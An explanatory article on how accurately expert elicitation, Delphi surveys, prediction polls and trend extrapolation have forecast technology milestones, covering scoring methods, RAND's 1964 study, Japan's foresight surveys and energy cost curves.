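# How accurate expert elicitation and prediction markets have been on technology milestones, and what that says about AI timelines

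## How technology forecasts are collected and scored

Technology forecasters estimate when a technical event will happen, or what a technology will cost or be able to do by some date. Governments use these estimates to choose which research to fund, and companies use them to decide what to build. The estimates come from specialists, large groups of volunteers, and people trading on the outcome. Researchers have compared many older estimates, on subjects from wind power to spacecraft, with what happened. Nobody can yet score forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence, whose published dates lie years or decades apart, so this record is the closest thing to a test of them.

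Each forecast is about a *technology milestone*, which is a defined technical event, or a defined level of cost or performance, whose date or value someone can later check. Much of the trouble with old forecasts comes from how their milestones were defined.

### Dates, levels and deadlines

A date forecast names the year in which a milestone will arrive, such as 2045 for people landing on Mars. Its error is measured in years, but the event may happen at any time or never, so nobody knows in advance when the forecast can be scored. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) deals with the same problem on a scale of hours. The three work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which forecasts when a river will flood or a strong wind will arrive.

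For cost or performance forecasts, experts estimate a value on a fixed date. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) asked 163 wind specialists for such forecasts in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*. Comparing a forecast with the actual value is simple if statisticians still measure the same thing when the date arrives, but often they don't. For example, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, encountered forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

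A yes-or-no forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity before 2035. The outcome is 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it doesn't. This makes scoring easy, but a plant that starts selling electricity a week late counts the same as one that never does.

### Asking experts, polling crowds, running markets

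Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from specialists about an uncertain quantity in their field, often as probability distributions. *Structured* elicitation adds a fixed procedure for choosing the experts, questioning them and combining their answers. One old form is the Delphi survey, in which an anonymous panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers before each new round. Some organisers also give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science.

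In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and the organisers score them. Participants need no credentials. Scientific American gave the example of a forecaster who puts Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the US presidential election at 70%. Hundreds of people answer the same question, and an *aggregation* rule combines their answers into one number. The rule may take a plain average or give more weight to people with good records.

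In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, rather than stating a probability. Observers read the price as a probability, so a price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar means roughly 30%.

Polls produced the most accurate forecasts in the best direct comparison with prediction markets, although economic theory favours markets. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices beat the simple mean of the poll answers. The most accurate forecasts came from polls in which teams of up to 15 people worked together and an algorithm gave more weight to the more skilled forecasters, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. The aggregation rule therefore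 mattered at least as much as the choice between trading and polling. These were political questions that came due within two seasons, and whether the ranking holds for technology twenty years out is unknown.

### Reading a median date from a curve

A forecaster who has thought about a milestone properly will have more in mind than one year. The fuller answer is a cumulative probability curve: for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. An invented example:

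| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it has happened | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

The *median date* is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2040. The chance of arrival between 2035 and 2040 is the difference between the curve's values in those years, 50% minus 30%, or 20%. The middle 80% of the probability lies between 2030 and 2100. Another forecaster could have the same median but a middle 80% of 2038 to 2043, so the median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. If it levels off below 50%, there is no median date.

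Survey researchers usually ask for a few points on the probability curve and estimate the rest. They ask either for the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year (*fixed-years framing*) or for the year at which that probability reaches a given level (*fixed-probabilities framing*).

Medians are used instead of the more familiar averages because an average date depends on the far end of the probability curve, such as whether the last 10% belongs in 2110 or 2500, which nobody scoring the forecast in 2050 can check. Taggart and colleagues proved that medians and other percentiles, unlike average dates, can be scored fairly while some events are still unresolved.

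A median date of 2040 means the forecaster sees an even chance that the event comes later, so about half of a well-calibrated forecaster's events should come after their median dates. People often misread the median as a prediction that the event will happen in that year, and call the forecaster wrong when the year passes without it. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of an event by 2040 and another gave 10%, and the event hasn't happened by then. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 50% and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the second by a factor of 1.8, which is a reason to shift one's view a little. A run of late events is stronger evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster would see 15 or more out of 20 events come after their median dates only about 2% of the time, assuming the events are independent.

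### Four measures of accuracy

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. The 70% forecast of a Clinton win scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 because she lost, and would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if she had won. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 either way. The continuous ranked probability score applies the same method to a curve that gives the probability that an event will have happened by each date. It adds up the squared differences at every date, counting the outcome as 0 before the event and 1 from the event onward.

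*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of ten events, about three should occur. Calibration describes a forecaster's whole record, and with only ten events, two or four occurring would also be consistent with good calibration.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know very little. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives the example of someone who predicts, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads. Or suppose that 30 out of 100 milestones happen. One forecaster gives every milestone a 30% chance. Another gives 50 of them a 10% chance, and 5 of those happen, and gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of those happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.17 rather than 0.21, where lower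 is better) because they distinguished the likelier milestones from the less likely ones.

Taggart and colleagues built a larger version with 10,000 simulated product failures. One forecaster, LowInfoLucy, always issues the same curve, which is correct for products in general. Another, HighInfoHannah, also knows part of each product's history. Neither makes a systematic error, but Lucy's average score on the curve measure is 1.37 and Hannah's is 0.50.

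Whether 0.17 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, so it should be compared with the score of a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" applied to the same questions. Weather forecasters routinely make this comparison. In a worked example from NOAA, the US weather agency, forecasts for one station have a Brier score of 0.085. Forecasting the average frequency every time would have scored 0.094, so the actual forecasts were only about 10% better.

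Muehlhauser found that old technology forecasts seldom come with a baseline for comparison, and baselines invented afterwards are unreliable. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast of a single date succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that date, so a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. After Mullins removed outliers, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time and forecasts from expert judgment 17%. Mullins concluded that every method did better than guessing. The test doesn't support that conclusion for expert judgment, because it was designed only to detect methods that did *worse* than guessing, and 17% is below 21% anyway. Muehlhauser, who commissioned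 the study, also found its random-guess model unconvincing. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the comparison with chance, although the methods were used on different questions.

For costs and other quantities, the usual check is *interval coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. If forecasters give twenty 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, coverage is 55% and the forecasters were overconfident. Overconfidence is the usual error. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that true values fall outside experts' ranges too often, and an article in the magazine Resources describes experts whose 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time.

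Forecasters can get high coverage just by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a million. The interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, one version adds 5% of the width to the distance by which the range missed, if it did. If the true cost is $100, a range of $20 to $200 scores 9, a range of $80 to $120 scores 2, and a range of $60 to $90 scores 11.5 (1.5 for width plus 10 for the miss).

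*Signed error*, which applies to date forecasts, is the actual year minus the forecast year. A technology that was forecast for 1990 but appeared in 1987 has an error of −3. A positive average means that events came later than forecast, on average. Errors of −3 and +3 average to zero, so analysts usually also report the average size of the errors, ignoring the sign.

### Forecasts that are still open

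Signed error can be calculated only for events that have a date. Of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, only 19 had one. Those 19 events came an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast, but this doesn't establish that experts are too cautious about technology, because the average leaves out the other 39 forecasts. Any of those events that happen decades after their forecast dates will shift the average in the other direction.

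The distortion also affects yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and 15 happen in the first three. Those 15 questions are settled, but the other 85 stay open because they can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Anyone who scores only the settled questions at that point will find that events given a 50% chance happened every time. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed by simulation that even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities looks miscalibrated under these conditions.

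The effect shows up in real data too. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The deadlines for 35 of these questions were still in the future, including one on whether the Taliban would take the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. The increase is small, but those questions were only 1.7% of the total, and their share could be far larger in a collection of long-range technology forecasts.

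Early scoring can even rank the wrong forecaster first. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, about 21% of the products had failed after four months. Hannah scored best on the full record, but on those failures alone the best score went to PessimisticPenny, who has the same information as Hannah but always expects failure too soon.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. Lehmann's is to drop every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already been settled. If the forecasters gave whole curves, Taggart and colleagues can keep every question by scoring each curve only up to the cut-off date and counting "not yet" as an outcome. With a six-month cut-off, their method again scores Hannah above Penny. Using one of these methods matters when scoring a list of predictions before all its deadlines have passed. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions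 about self-driving cars, AI and space in January 2018 that run to 2050. He began scoring them yearly in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), with 31 years still to go.

### Wording and who does the marking

In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins's team judged that 41% of the forecasts they rated needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation before they could score them.

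The score then depends partly on who interprets the wording. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them. "True" or "weakly true" made up 42% of the marks in one group and 30% in a second group, recruited through another website. Kurzweil himself counted fewer predictions, and marked 102 of 108 correct in one version and 127 of 147 in another.

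The definition of success can affect a forecast's score as much as the person scoring it does. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found higher accuracy when they asked only whether a forecast had pointed to a promising trend that had since made significant progress. They also argue for judging whether a technology is ready, regardless of whether anyone bought it, because sales also depend on market conditions. That is reasonable for a military planner, but an investor would want to judge by sales, and the same forecast could pass one test and fail the other.

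### Outcomes that move together

A reader commenting on Armstrong's post imagined someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. The predictions would almost certainly all come true or all fail, so a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 would be about as much evidence as one correct guess.

Real collections of forecasts have a milder form of the problem. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Every forecasting method tested underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the misses share a cause and are not six separate pieces of evidence that forecasters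 are too cautious. Co-author Professor Anadon similarly cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

A standard formula estimates how much evidence is lost to correlation. If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent outcomes. For 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20 / 6.7, or about three. The run of 15 late milestones out of 20 looked damaging when the events were treated as independent, but a single funding cut or recession could have delayed most of them.

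## Delphi surveys checked decades later: RAND and Japan

Some of the oldest technology forecasts that anyone can check in bulk come from Delphi surveys. The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mostly for the US military, developed the method. Gordon and Helmer tried it on forecasts up to 50 years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

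The panellists never met, because Gordon and Helmer wanted expert opinion without the effects of a meeting, where a good speaker or a famous person can sway the others and people dislike backing down from an opinion they have stated in public.

### Four rounds at RAND

Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and 14 or 15 people replied in a typical round. The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.

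In the second round, the panellists divided their probability for each item among a series of periods, from the next few years to after 2013, which gave each person a median date. Gordon and Helmer then took the median of those dates across the panel, along with the lower and upper quartiles, which mark the range of the middle half of the dates. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

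Ten of the 49 items already showed reasonable agreement. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer told the panel the consensus on those ten and let anyone who strongly disagreed object. They also picked 17 of the other 39, reworded some, and asked for dates again. Panelists whose dates were unusually early or late had to give a short reason.

The fourth round passed those reasons on. Most of the panel expected that by about 2000 it would be possible to correct some hereditary defects by altering genes. A minority thought this would take longer or never happen, because the treatment would have to reach the embryo, and someone would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the womb. The panel's dates for this item and one other moved as follows, with the quartiles in brackets:

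| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median forecast for personality drugs moved by 67 years in two rounds. Persuasion may have contributed little to this shift, because the question's wording and the panel's membership had also changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that sharper wording had narrowed the range.

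Rewording could also change the question itself. The automation panel first estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer changed the item to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "comprehends" only meant being able to answer printed questions, and the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. The panel now agreed much more closely, but on a far more modest milestone than the original one, and no machine had reached even that by 2000.

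Across all the repeated questions, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five eighths of the original, but a panel can agree on the wrong date. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that showing people the group's answers still puts some social pressure on them, though a milder and anonymous kind. They also regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and not letting the rest of the panel criticise those reasons.

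Even after four rounds, the ranges were wide for distant events. The gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time from the survey to the median date. A milestone with a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

Part of the uncertainty was about what governments would do. The weapons panel gave one set of dates assuming current levels of effort and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the crash programme at least halved the expected wait. When the panel then had to give a single unconditional date, its precision (the inverse of the gap between the quartiles) fell by 30%, because the panellists also had to guess whether there would be a crash programme.

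### What became of the RAND forecasts

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. Some of the forecasts can be set beside what happened:

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, simple and cheap birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | The pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 |
| Automatic translation | By 1984 | In everyday use only decades later |
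| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Has not happened |
| Fusion power | 1986 | No working power station |
| People landing on Mars | By 2000 | Has not happened |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | First clear successes of gene therapy around 2000 |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

RAND's own retrospective is more favorable. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair if the panels are judged only on whether they imagined things that later existed, but it ignores the dates. It also credits the panel with predicting the pill, which women could already buy.

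Mullins scored the same report by date. Under the 30% rule described in the previous section, an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990. Only 11 of the 61 RAND forecasts that the team could check succeeded. A few of the failures are unfair to RAND. For example, the panel forecast that soldiers would carry lightweight rocket weapons by 1984. This counted as a failure because the bazooka dates from 1942, but the panel presumably had something newer in mind.

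A baseline forecast of population would have been more accurate than the panel's. The panel deliberately went below the existing trend, mainly because it expected birth control to spread. World population was about 3.1 billion in 1963 and growing at roughly 2% a year. Continuing that rate gives 6.4 billion in 2000, an error of 0.3 billion, while the panel's forecast was 1 billion too low. The panel correctly expected growth to slow, but expected it too early. Bauman notes that its forecast of 8 billion people by 2100 was about 80 years late.

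The panels' confidence can be checked too, because three of them also gave the year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. A milestone with an even chance by 1984 had a 90% chance by 2000, and one with an even chance by 2000 had a 90% chance by about 2029. Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's study come from this RAND report, and none of the forecasts it analysed extends beyond 2000. If the same ratio held for them, at least four in five should have come true by 2018, when Mullins checked them. Only 22 of the 61 had, including three that Mullins left out of the statistics as outliers. Vague wording may explain some of the shortfall, but it is hard to believe it explains all of it.

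### Japan marks its own surveys

Since 1971, Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years, each looking roughly 30 years ahead. The first five, from 1971 to 1992, each covered 644 to 1,149 topics and drew 1,316 to 2,482 replies. They had two rounds instead of RAND's four, and the median answer served as the forecast date.

*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports how those five surveys had turned out by the end of 2009. The ninth survey's twelve expert panels marked each topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised, and judged about 70% to be at least partially realised. They didn't compare the forecast years with the actual years, because it was often difficult to say exactly when a topic had been realised.

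The 70% is therefore the share of topics that had arrived by 2009, whether on time or 25 years late. It reflects the choice of topics more than the accuracy of the dates. Still, listing hundreds of technologies in the 1970s and having most of them arrive is an achievement. The surveys anticipated services delivered over a network, for example. The 1971 survey expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. Every later survey included similar topics, though none of the five used the word "internet".

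The standard for partial realisation was lenient. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, and the assessors had marked all of them as only partially realised. Two of these, both forecast for 2017, were artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process and an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion. It isn't obvious what had happened by 2009 to justify that rating for either.

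Somatic cloning, which means copying an animal from an ordinary body cell, arrived far ahead of the forecast. The 1971 survey expected a technique for laboratory animals by 2000. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. They answered just before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. They had 26 more years of biology to draw on than the 1971 panel but gave a later date. The two topics aren't quite the same, so this is only an anecdote. Yokoo blames the use of the median forecast, which hides any minority who saw the breakthrough coming.

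The opposite happened with drugs or other measures to prevent metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body. In 1977 the panel expected them by 1993. The topic later appeared under two fields, with different expected dates: 1999 and 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected the technique by 2023 and general use in clinics by 2032. Over 32 years the earliest expected date moved 30 years later, and the goal stayed roughly 14 to 21 years away. The expected date for city traffic control also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

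Repeated topics also affect the 70% figure. Most of the failed topics that Yokoo lists as having non-technical causes appeared in more than one survey, so a single problem could count as several failures. Network services and emergency medicine also recurred, and those count as several successes. The 4,320 topics in the five surveys therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

Technical difficulty was the most common reason topics failed, as with the HIV vaccine that respondents to the 1992 survey expected by 2003. Other topics failed because something better came along or people lost interest. The same respondents expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but other technology displaced it. A forecaster could have correctly predicted everything ISDN would let people do and still have been wrong on this topic.

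Forecasts did well in health, life science, the environment and security, and badly in transport and energy. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics with dates after 2010, and assessors judged 29 of them at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics with such distant dates had arrived early.

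### Scoring the dates, and the second round

Japan's 70% would have been much lower if topics had counted only when they arrived close to their forecast dates. In Mullins's data, 236 of about 420 forecasts came true at some point, but only 152 came true close enough to the forecast date to count as successes. The date rule therefore removed about a third of the forecasts that came true, and nearly half of the expert ones (9 out of 19). As a rough estimate, the same losses would lower Japan's 70% to between 37% and 45%.

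Even that range includes credit for topics that Japan's assessors judged only partly realised. Transport and energy would presumably fall below it, since fewer of their topics had been realised even partly.

A second round is meant to improve people's answers by letting them see what others think. Japan's assessment can't show whether the answers improved, because it didn't compare the predicted dates with what happened.

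Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions in RAND's tests converge from round to round, mainly between the first and the second, and that accuracy rises where it can be checked. Those tests used questions whose answers the organisers could readily verify. On a question of fact, some panellists may know roughly the right answer and hold firm while the others move towards them. Nobody on a technology panel knows what will happen in 15 years, so the group may converge on its own average without becoming more accurate.

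Answers in the Japanese surveys converged modestly when the questions were repeated. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared answers before and after repetition in the tenth survey. The median date moved for about 20% of topics, usually to two or three years later. The spread of answers shrank for about half of the topics, to around five years. Forecasts for distant topics changed most, as did forecasts of when a technology would be in use in society rather than when it would first work.

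A five-year spread measures only how much the experts differ from one another. It looks precise for something a decade or two away, and a reader could easily mistake it for the range in which the event will probably fall. The organisers of the tenth survey based their main analysis on the answers given before the questionnaire was repeated, because they wanted to keep the variety of opinion.

### Reviews that pool many forecasts

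Mullins's study is the largest of several that collect forecasts from many sources and score them by the same rule. Analysts at Mullins's firm, Bryce Space and Technology, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND. They looked for at least two independent sources on each outcome and verified 435. They lacked the time or information to verify the rest, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate.

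Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 42% for qualitative trends, 38% for models, 31% for scenarios and 17% for expert judgment. These differences partly reflect which documents the forecasts came from. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from the RAND report, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. Among numerical trend forecasts, the success rate ranged from 20% in a UN report on agriculture to 68% in NASA's *Outlook for Space*, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods. The 17% is therefore a fair measure of RAND's 1964 panels, but much weaker evidence about experts in general.

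In an earlier study from the same firm, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were again the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

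Mullins's data don't support this division of labour. Only 33% of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 67% of those from numerical trends, and experts were worst at predicting both whether and when. But the subjects differed. The UN's trend forecasts were about the growth of cities, which was never in much doubt, while RAND's panels had to say whether people would live on the Moon. Neither study tested both methods on the same long-range questions, so it remains open whether experts are better than trends at predicting if something will happen.

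Albright (2002) checked a list, made by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967, of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, estimates that about 45% of the full list came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If that means they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to happen, they were badly overconfident, by a similar margin to RAND's panels.

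Forecasts of military technology scored highest. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five authors writing in the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them, with four to ten scoring each forecast. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

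Several features of the scoring explain why this is about twice the 37% that Mullins found for technology. A forecast counted as true if any developed country had a tested and qualified system by 2020, even if no army had bought it. Forecasts were not penalized if the system arrived early, so RAND's bazooka would have passed. Judges could also give partial credit, and most who scored the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half a point. The scoring was harsh in one respect. When an author had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti removed the caveat and scored a plain statement that it would exist. The 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the systems were already well advanced in the 1990s, or what a simple rule such as "everything now in development will work by 2020" would have scored.

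Another weakness of Mullins's set is that it contains no forecasts that an event would *not* happen by some date. Someone who says yes to everything will score well on such a set if most of the events happen. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked a rare exception, a set of 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to happen within 30 years and nine not to, and they were right about 13 of the 18 (72%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The sample is small, but the forecasters couldn't have reached that score through optimism alone.

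### Whether longer forecasts are less accurate

The two studies from Mullins's firm seem to disagree about whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years.

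Some of the conflict disappears once the scoring rule is taken into account. Because the permitted error is 30% of the forecast's length, a 5-year forecast can miss by 1.5 years and a 30-year forecast by 9. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed at each distance, and the chance rises from about 7% at 5 years to 32% at 30. The following comparison uses those figures and assumes that forecasts were spread evenly within each band:

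| Forecast length | Forecasts | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | About 17% |
| Over 20 years | 252 | 37% | About 31% |

The success rate stays flat at longer horizons only because the target gets wider. At ten years the forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, but beyond 20 years they did barely better. The random-guess model is crude, as noted in the previous section, but the target widens by simple arithmetic, and any reasonable version of the model would show that. All the expert forecasts for more than 35 years ahead failed.

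This doesn't remove the whole conflict. Between 11 and 20 years, the forecasts in Mullins's study succeeded 34% of the time, more than twice the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for their long forecasts under the same rule. The choice of documents is a likely reason. Two NASA reports supplied 65 of the forecasts in Mullins's study, and 34 of those succeeded. If all 65 counted as technology forecasts, the remaining technology forecasts succeeded 13 times out of 63, or 21%, which is much closer to the Fye result. NASA was also partly forecasting its own work, an advantage most forecasters lack.

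### Computing, and the direction of the errors

The reviews agree most about computing, where forecasts were relatively accurate. Albright's 80% for computing is far above the figures for other fields. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though their data didn't explain why. In Yokoo's assessment, a high share of information technology topics were fully realised. Kott and Perconti found forecasts much more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those with physical effects. A plausible reason is that chips became cheaper and faster at a steady rate for decades, so even a rough extrapolation worked. But all these studies cover the same long boom in computing, so they are close to a single observation, and they don't show that computing will stay predictable if the trend changes.

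The large reviews by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins found that forecasts overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. However, experts in the UK's foresight programme were too optimistic at short range, expecting developments sooner than they came.

RAND's space panel suggests how this can happen. Its members agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected the space programme to keep. The Moon landing took place on schedule in 1969, but the lunar base and the crewed flights past Mars and Venus, which were supposed to follow by 1984, depended on money that the US government never provided.

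## Energy technology costs: expert estimates against cost curves

Researchers have come closer in energy than in any other field to testing expert forecasts and trend forecasts on the same questions. Analysts ask engineers and managers what solar panels, wind farms or nuclear plants will cost in a given year, and statisticians forecast the same costs from past data alone. Both kinds of forecast give a cost for a specific year, so it is easier to judge whether they came true than it was with the forecasts from RAND's panels.

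### How a cost elicitation runs

Many expert elicitations rely on long interviews with fewer than 20 people. For *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) instead sent an online questionnaire to 645 wind specialists in companies, universities and government, including 184 they had already identified as leading experts. They received 140 replies.

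The organisers then define the cost, which for power plants is usually the *levelized cost*, the average cost of a unit of electricity over the plant's life, including the return that lenders and shareholders require. Wiser and colleagues asked experts about the cost of a typical new project in their own region, in 2019 dollars, and told them to assume that interest rates and steel prices would stay the same.

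Interviewers then brief the experts on common errors, such as overconfidence and anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number they saw. To reduce these errors, interviewers often ask for the highest and lowest plausible costs before the middle one, and ask how the true cost could fall outside that range.

The expert usually gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost for the stated year. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true cost will be below the lowest figure, and a 90% chance that it will be between the lowest and the highest. Wiser and colleagues used the 10th and 90th percentiles, and worried that people would misunderstand them. For example, an expert might build the low-cost case by taking a 10th-percentile value for each of five ingredients, such as construction and financing. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them turning out that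 well would be 1 in 100,000.

Finally, the organisers pool the answers. Suppose one expert's 90% range is $40 to $60 and another's is $70 to $110. Averaging the endpoints gives $55 to $85. Averaging the probabilities, giving each expert's curve half the weight, produces a range of about $42 to $106 if both curves are bell-shaped. This range is about twice as wide because it preserves the disagreement between the experts. How often a panel's ranges contain the true cost therefore depends partly on the pooling method, which the experts never see.

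### Two formulas for falling costs

The rival forecasts need only past data. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, ties the cost of a product to the total number ever made. The cost falls by a fixed share each time that total doubles:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*X* / *X*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is today's cost, *X*₀ is cumulative production so far, and *X* is cumulative production at the forecast date. The fraction by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, 1 − 2^(−*b*), is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 20% (*b* = 0.32), a device that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and $51 after three.

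Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, but forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed share, *m*, each year:

*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *m*)^*t*

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar modules have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. At that rate, a $100 module would cost about $28 after ten years.

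The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the cost of batteries falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production grows 60% a year. At that rate, cumulative production doubles about every 18 months and the cost falls 20% a year. Production of most products with good data has grown steadily, so it is hard to tell from past data which law is better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' forecast errors and found them highly correlated, although the Wright's law forecasts had the advantage of information about future production.

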